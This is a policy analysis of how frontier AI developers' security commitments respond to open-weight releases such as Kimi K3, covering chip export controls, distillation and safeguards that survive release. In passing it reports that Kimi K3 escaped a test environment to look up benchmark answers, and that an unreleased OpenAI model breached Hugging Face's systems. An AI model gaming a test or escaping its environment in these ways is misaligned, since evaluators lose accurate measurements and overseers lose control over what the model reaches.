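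The fourth condition does little when the other developer has published its weights. Nobody guards the public copies, so almost any safeguard on OpenAI's servers would be more protective. The condition limits OpenAI more when a developer with closed weights triggers the clause, but then OpenAI would need to know how well that developer protects its models, which people outside the company usually can't find out.

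Most of the restraint therefore has to come from the second condition, which counts only severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A change that increased ordinary cybercrime might not meet that threshold. The company's governance framework is stricter because it covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A reduction that satisfied one document might still conflict with the other.

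OpenAI's leadership makes the decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. When the advisory group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which can include outside models. The four conditions don't apply to that ordinary judgement, so a careless outside release could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without any announcement.

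An announcement would also be hard to check if nobody knew the original standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, says OpenAI's security level is impossible to evaluate because the principles the company published are too general. A promise to disclose a reduction is more useful when the developer starts from a named level, such as RAND's SL3.

The clause may soon change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a successor, so the April 2025 version still stands.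 In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied that version's hacking threshold when it classed Astra as the company's first Critical model. The 2025 text doesn't specify what security a Critical model needs, so the clause has no written level to lower for Astra.

OpenAI tightened its protections that summer, although Moonshot had just published Kimi K3. It paused some training for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The clause's third condition requires an announcement, and OpenAI hasn't made one. This is fair evidence that the company hasn't used the clause, but outside releases may still have influenced its ordinary decisions.

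### Tegmark's objection

The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, told Fortune (2025) that the race to the bottom was speeding up. He was objecting to the wider competition to build AI that exceeds human abilities, which he thinks companies continue despite the dangers they admit.

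OpenAI wrote the fourth condition to avoid such a race. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to a change in the world that the company would first have to confirm. It also stresses that OpenAI's safeguards would remain the stronger ones. OpenAI can also argue that safeguards that no longer reduce the risk still slow legitimate users, including people who defend computer systems.

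Both sides are partly right, because the condition limits how far OpenAI can fall but lets the least careful developer set the limit. Suppose two companies protect their models at level 10 on an invented scale, and an outsider protects a comparable model at level 2. If the first company drops to 3, the second, which has the same rule, can do so too. Both would then have lost most of their protection while staying above the outsider. If the outsider published its weights, its level would be 0 and the limit would be lower still.

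The second condition should prevent this if each company applies it honestly. But each would judge its own reduction after the others had already raised the risk, and could conclude that its own contribution was small. Having an independent body assess the reductions together would address most of Tegmark's objection, but OpenAI's clause doesn't provide for this.

### Google DeepMind's change of wording

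Google DeepMind's conditions have always been vaguer. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, warned that the company's adoption of the measures "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.0, from that September, dropped the warning but kept the reasoning. It recommends some measures for the whole industry and says that Google DeepMind's adoption of them would reduce the risk to society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection.

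The newer wording is less of an escape clause because it no longer mentions the possibility that Google DeepMind won't act. But it still isn't a firm commitment, since it doesn't specify what the company would do if others refused, or how many would have to refuse. So far, the company has asked more of itself as open models improved, raising the recommended security for some models in version 3.1.

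The reasoning goes too far when applied to weight security. In the earlier example, a stricter floor kept 70 per cent of its benefit even though a careless outsider had a 30 per cent risk of theft. Protection by some developers is worth less than protection by all, but it is worthless only if the outsider is certain to lose or publish an equally good model.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

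Anthropic moved in the other direction, from a firmer promise to a conditional one. In its May 2025 policy, it publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. GovAI explains that, from the first version in 2023, this commitment included a promise to pause if the measures weren't ready. As an exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

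Version 3.0, released in February 2026, made the dependence on other developers much more central. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company admits that this situation hasn't yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the industry. Version 3.4, from July 2026, appears to be the latest.

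An appendix on competitors links the two parts. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as needed, but only until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic also commits to following its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. It can still choose to pause in other cases, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 after readers found the text unclear.

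An outside release can therefore end Anthropic's duty to delay, but it doesn't automatically lower the security the company already has. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current standard, introduced with Claude Opus 4, whatever its competitors do. Their actions mainly affect the higher level, roughly SL4, that Anthropic recommends for the industry.

Anthropic can also justify going ahead with a model on the basis of marginal risk, by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic means "unavoidably" literally, it can't count risks from a competitor's model that regulation could still stop. When the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, its risk report must compare competitors' abilities and protections, explain the benefits of going ahead, and list what Anthropic did to warn the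 public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic has also promised to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is low.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes the new policy's basic principle as flexibility. The complaint bears on any shared floor. A signatory accepts the cost partly because it expects others to keep their word, and it will expect less of a company that has already rewritten a promise. Anthropic could answer that a promise it would break under pressure is worse than one with its limits written down. But the company made the change before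 the situation it feared had arisen.

### The rules side by side

The table sets out when each rule allows weaker protection, or releases the developer from stronger protection.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer compares | Who decides | Whether protection can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A more capable model is available to download | The capabilities of the two models, by an undefined measure | The signatory, which reports to the AI Office | A new or improved model needs a new comparison |
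| OpenAI, version 2 | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Overall risk, and both developers' safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight | No rule for restoring it |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | None stated, though some measures depend on the whole field for their effect | Whether all relevant developers give similar protection | No special process | No rule |
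| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic has no clear lead, and no confidence that others follow its recommendations | Competitors' capabilities and protections | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk is a major factor | Stricter duties apply again if it regains a clear lead; a risk report is due every three to six months |

The EU Code's exemption depends mainly on capability, while OpenAI's clause starts from conduct. An outside developer that keeps its weights private but has poor security could trigger OpenAI's clause but never the EU exemption. The EU's starting point is better for decisions about guarding weights, because a given attacker may be unable to get a poorly guarded private model but can always get a published one.

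The last column matters because restoring security doesn't recover a copy stolen in the meantime. Suppose a company relaxes security on a model for six months, then learns from a better test that the model was more dangerous than any public one. At the illustrative theft rates used earlier, 2 per cent a month without the floor and 0.5 per cent with it, the chance that somebody has already stolen a copy is 11 per cent (1 − 0.98⁶) instead of 3 per cent, and the company might not know about the theft. It therefore makes sense to demand more evidence for lowering a floor than for raising one. None of the four rules explicitly requires this, although OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation comes close.

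### When outsiders raise the level needed

An outside release can also be a reason for more security. Under Anthropic's recommendation for models that automate research, the required level depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible safety regime. Its recommendation for models that could help design new biological weapons uses a similar test. The required level is therefore higher if a well-funded developer, or the state behind it, stays outside than if that developer joins and others can trust it. Google DeepMind doubts the value of acting alone when there is such an outsider, but for Anthropic the outsider is a reason to aim for SL4.

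Open releases also raise the security a developer needs by making attackers better. RAND drew up the measures for its levels in 2024, when criminals didn't have free models that could take over a small company's network or turn a Firefox patch into an exploit. A criminal group with K3.1 Pro may now manage attacks that used to take a professional team. A developer therefore needs stronger measures to stop that group than it did two years ago, even though the nominal level hasn't changed.

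The two inferences apply to different models, so they conflict less than they seem to. K3.1 Pro reduces the value of guarding models that are worse than it at every dangerous task, but increases the protection needed by models that are still better. A signatory could reasonably relax the controls on an old model while tightening them on its newest one.

Anthropic's argument against acting alone is also weaker for security than for pauses. A developer that stops training falls behind those that carry on, which is the harm Anthropic fears. Guarding weights protects a developer's lead from theft by competitors, and sets the developer back only as far as the security slows its work. That slowdown may be large at SL5 but is probably small at SL3, so a competitor's carelessness is a poor reason to go below SL3 for any model that still has a lead worth stealing.

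## Choose measures that reach developers who have not signed

None of the four rules compared above binds Moonshot or DeepSeek, so a signatory can rewrite its own policy without changing what those two companies publish. Governments and the companies themselves have more influence over those releases. Some available measures would lengthen the lag and give defenders more time, and others would make a free model less dangerous when it appears.

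### The EU AI Act and foreign developers

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that the Act applies to any model a developer makes available in the EU, even by posting it on Hugging Face. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks and protect it against intruders, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it has signed the Code. Non-signatories such as Meta and Alibaba are therefore already legally required to provide some minimum of weight security for any model that poses systemic risk and that they offer in the EU.

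The Act exempts free and open-source models from many of its duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so it reaches the threshold at

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

or 16 trillion. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, but DeepSeek used nearly that much for a smaller model in 2024, so K3 is probably over the threshold.

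K3 might not qualify for the exemption anyway. De Gregorio points out that the meaning of "free and open-source" is disputed, and that most open-weight models fail the strictest definition because their developers keep the training data secret. K3 also has a custom licence. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that some companies selling access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that products above certain user or revenue thresholds must carry its branding.

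Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and a developer valued at more than $20 billion could afford that. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, but copies would remain available everywhere else. The Commission doesn't appear to have used either power against an open-weight developer.

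The Act has the most influence before a model is published, while a developer that wants European customers can still change it. De Gregorio notes that access controls and monitoring no longer work after publication. He would aim the rules at specific dangerous abilities, such as consistent success at building exploits, because a threshold based on computing power can miss an efficient model. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models with two to three trillion.

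### Testing before release

Amodei's July statement for Anthropic called for mandatory pre-release tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. These tests matter more for open models because they are the last chance to change or stop the release.

The short delay between Kimi K3's launch and the planned release of its weights gave UK AISI and CAISI time to publish a joint assessment. They reported, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due, that K3 was well behind the leading models at hacking. If they had found the opposite, they could have warned people but could not have ordered a company in Beijing to keep the weights private.

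The test was also less demanding than an open release requires. The institutes tested Moonshot's hosted version, but an attacker would have the weights and could train the model further, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. A week may be too short to find everything. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, writes that K3 drew scrutiny in August, after its weights were released, for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

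American policy has moved towards testing. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 reviving a safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier. Forkast reports that a White House framework under Executive Order 14409 was due on 1 August. An American review can bind developers in the United States, but it affects Chinese developers only to the extent that they need American customers, hosts or chips. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes Anthropic's proposal for a regulator that would screen advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft, but it would have the same limited reach over Chinese developers.

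Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China would suffer from them too. China had rules covering open models by 2023, but *Beyond the Binary* found that they dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for dangerous abilities.

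### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has authority over Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai that no Western government has, and in October it proposed a rule that might affect them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a draft list of export bans and restrictions, with 23 new entries on AI. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems.

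The effect on open models depends on whether officials would treat posting weights online as an export, and whether they would treat a general model that can write malware as malware-generation technology. If they do both, China could block the most dangerous open releases before they happen. If they apply the rule only to specialised hacking tools, the public frontier won't change.

EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that companies must register certain exports in advance until the government settles the final list. The proposal evidently didn't prevent Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the draft appeared.

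### Limits on American use of Chinese models

American officials have repeatedly considered restricting the use of Chinese open models in the United States, according to a July Axios report summarised by PPC Land. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department circulated draft rules under its supply-chain powers, and considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Officials who feared harming innovation stopped all of these plans. By July the government was relying on slower methods, including procurement rules and the threat of blacklisting.

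Such limits would have little effect on misuse. Amodei objects that attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and a criminal who downloads K3.1 Pro at home won't follow procurement rules. A ban would reduce Moonshot's income from American customers and hosts, which might eventually slow its next model, but there is no good estimate of how much that income matters.

The argument for limits is stronger in sensitive systems. A hidden backdoor in a foreign model could harm whoever uses it, and a government department can avoid that harm by using something else. This is a reason for narrow procurement rules, but they don't protect a hospital from attackers who use the same model.

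No general American ban appears to be in force, and the government has hesitated to blacklist individual developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

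The threat of restrictions produced a public argument in late July. Microsoft took one side in an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 companies that had signed it by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. Google also signed, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributes the campaign to the shock of Kimi K3's launch.

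The signatories' economic case is strong. A hospital or factory that can download a model doesn't have to pay frontier prices for routine work, and it keeps control of its data and whatever it builds on the model. Open weights also create competition among model developers and among the companies that supply chips, hosting and applications. Amodei agrees with much of this and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

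The two sides disagree about safety. The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. Outsiders can examine an open model for failures that only the developer might see in a closed one. The signatories add that a few closed models would be single points of failure for everyone who depends on them.

Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, and that wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. He wants each model tested to settle the question.

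For software, the evidence so far doesn't clearly favor either side. Project Glasswing found far more flaws than maintainers could repair, so giving every maintainer a powerful model wouldn't have removed the main obstacle. But a company with its own security team can use K3.1 Pro to search old, private code that it doesn't want to send to Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei's position is stronger in biology, because a better model can't manufacture and deliver a vaccine.

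An incident that summer supports both sides. Axios reports that export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, after a dispute with the White House about a security flaw. No government could have taken K3 offline once its weights were public, which is the strongest argument for caution about open release. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that open models' growing hacking ability creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But the incident also shows why the letter's signatories worry about dependence on a single supplier. Anthropic's customers lost access to their models, while a company running K3 on its own machines would have been unaffected.

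The signatories admit that a developer can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still argue against prohibition, and Amodei doesn't dispute that. They disagree about whether a developer should have to produce evidence of safety before publishing the weights. A government can lift a mistaken restriction but can't reverse a mistaken release. That is a reason to test the few most capable models before release, but not to hold back the many that are clearly weaker than models already available.

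Anthropic isn't alone in having money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and cloud companies charge to host them.

### Chip export controls

Amodei's preferred measure is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. This would affect a developer whether it publishes its weights, sells access to a closed model or trains in secret for the army. It would lengthen the lag but would not affect models that are already public.

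For years, Chinese companies could avoid American export rules by renting chips in other countries. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November, aims to stop this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now require a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies.

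Days later, the Commerce Department added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms in the region to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department cited a significant risk that the firms would divert chips, but didn't say any of them had done so.

The best evidence on what the rule might achieve comes from anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

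If such a slowdown raised the time between leading open models, P, from six months to 12, the earlier formula for the average lag, L + P/2, implies that the lag would rise by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on arrival as the last. That would be a large gain compared with the current lag of four to eight months. But it assumes that no other open developer fills the gap, and Amazon and Nvidia also publish models and have no trouble getting chips.

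Companies can also get around export controls. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the export rules. Companies can get more from the chips they already have, too, as Moonshot did with the training methods behind K3. Both make it harder to maintain a gap.

If chip controls work, they also change the incentive to steal weights. A state with few chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model, so each theft is worth less to it. But a developer that can no longer train its own frontier model has more reason to steal one. Signatories therefore shouldn't treat a successful chip policy as a reason to relax their security.

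### Action against distillation

The letter's signatories and Amodei agree most about distillation. Both want targeted legal and commercial measures against its abuse. The signatories add that distillation is a normal way to improve and test models, and warn against restricting it broadly. A law could respect both positions by penalising fake accounts and ban evasion, while leaving developers free to train on outputs they have permission to use.

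Like chip controls, this would lengthen the lag without making open models safer. There is now a little evidence that the American companies' own defences are working. One of The Business Times' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay of GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes the US government and American developers clamping down on methods that Chinese companies have long relied on. But one source's explanation for one delayed model is weak evidence, and K3.1 Pro came out close to the frontier after those defences had tightened.

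Enforcement is slow because a distiller looks like any other customer at first. PPC Land cites Anthropic's admission that it can often identify the accounts only after a lot of distillation has happened, so the company wants government help. Axios reports that critics find Anthropic an awkward advocate because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. The settlement affects Anthropic's credibility more than the strength of its argument. A bigger difficulty is that distillers can use strong open models as the teacher instead of Claude.

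### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Publishers can also set limits on themselves. Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro is the most detailed example, because the company measured the model with and without the change.

Moonshot AI found that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as training continued. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. It removed both for the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take full control.

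| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

These are Moonshot's own figures, as Constantin and Moonshot's announcement give them. The gain from K3 to the unfiltered model was 57.2 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker can recover some of that reduction by trying again. If attempts were independent, an 81 per cent chance of success within three attempts would rise to 89 per cent within four. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a fourth attempt would probably help less, but it would take the attacker little effort.

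Another limit is that attackers can choose the best free model, so when the publisher of that model holds back, attackers lose only the difference between it and the next-best one. On this test, Moonshot's restraint lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points but lowered the best public score by only 4.8 points, from 90.5 to 85.7 per cent, because attackers could still use DeepSeek's model.

Moonshot says it doesn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It judged K3.1 Pro acceptable because closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking. This baseline rises as closed models improve, and it wouldn't stop many releases now, because open models already trail by four to seven months in hacking. But it is a public standard that others can hold Moonshot to, and it might matter if an open developer ever took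 the lead.

### Delaying the weights

Moonshot and Z.ai have recently waited 11 to 14 days after launching a model to release its weights, which gives governments a little time to test it first. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot published K3's weights along with some of the software it uses to run the model.

Waiting longer to release weights would lengthen the lag. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot had waited 90 days instead of 12, it would have been 142 days behind, provided no other open model overtook it first. The company would still have earned money from its service, so this may be the cheapest concession a publisher could make. Competition discourages it, because a developer that waits three months may publish a model that a rival has already beaten.

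Delaying a release is useful only if someone uses the time. AISI published its comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 about five weeks after the weights became public, too late to inform the release. During a long delay, the publisher would also need to guard a valuable closed model. Signatories could offer to help with that, or invite publishers to accept a security floor that lasts only until the weights are public.

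### Safeguards that survive release

The most useful safeguard for an open model would be one nobody could remove, but researchers don't have one yet. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" open models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

One line of research trains a model to resist later attempts to change it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) then showed that small changes to the attack could defeat such methods. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge such criticism but think it is too early to give up on the approach.

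Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better than earlier methods. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times better than earlier methods, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

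The attack in that experiment was small. By the same rule of thumb as before, it took about 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one modern AI chip could do in less than a day. The result is therefore good evidence of protection against casual misuse, but much weaker evidence of protection against a well-funded group.

Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Instructions for handling a pathogen are specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out, whereas hacking draws on the general programming skill that customers pay for. K3.1 Pro fits this explanation. Moonshot removed the security material but kept the programming, and the model still solved 81 per cent of its exploit tasks. Moonshot also started from K3, so the filtering couldn't affect what K3 had already learned.

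Modular training is a newer alternative that Amodei calls promising, based on work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. The developer steers what the model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate group of parameters, then deletes that group before release. In an earlier experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a version of this technique to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method for making a finished model forget. The technique also worked better than filtering when some of the data was mislabeled. It is not yet known whether it works as well in a model thousands of times larger.

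If dangerous capabilities can be confined to a separate module, a developer could publish the main model and give the module only to people it has checked, such as hospital security teams or vaccine researchers. Özcan and colleagues and De Gregorio both propose roughly this kind of tiered access. The module would need the same protection as a closed model's weights, because anyone with the public model could add a leaked module to it. Signatories could use the method too, since a thief who stole only the main model would get a less dangerous system.

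### Which measures reach which developers

The table shows which measures reach each of three kinds of outsider. Only measures that act on training itself reach a state that builds models in secret.

| Measure | Publishes its weights | Keeps its weights closed | Trains in secret for a state | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties before release; little control over copies afterwards | Applies if it offers the model in the EU | No effect | In force, with fines possible since August |
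| Mandatory testing | Could change or stop a release | Could set conditions for sale | No effect | US review revived in June; no global rule |
| Limits on American use of Chinese models | Loses customers; attackers unaffected | Loses customers | No effect | Considered several times; no general ban apparent |
| Chip export controls | Slower releases, so a longer lag | Slower training | Slower training, unless it gets chips illegally | Remote-access rule in force since 19 November |
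| Action against distillation | Longer lag, unless open models can replace the teacher | The same | The same, if it relies on American outputs | Company defences and a US advisory; sanctions under discussion in July |
| China's export controls | Could block a release, if publishing counts as exporting | Could limit sales abroad | No effect | Draft published in October, with registration in the meantime |
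| Removing dangerous training data | Less harm, mainly where the danger is specialised knowledge | Less for a thief to gain | No effect | Voluntary; Moonshot did it for K3.1 Pro |
| Delaying the weights | Longer lag and time for tests | Not relevant | No effect | Voluntary; 11 to 14 days for recent Chinese models |
| Modular training and removal-resistant safeguards | Less harm until someone restores the ability | Less for a thief to gain | No effect | Research |
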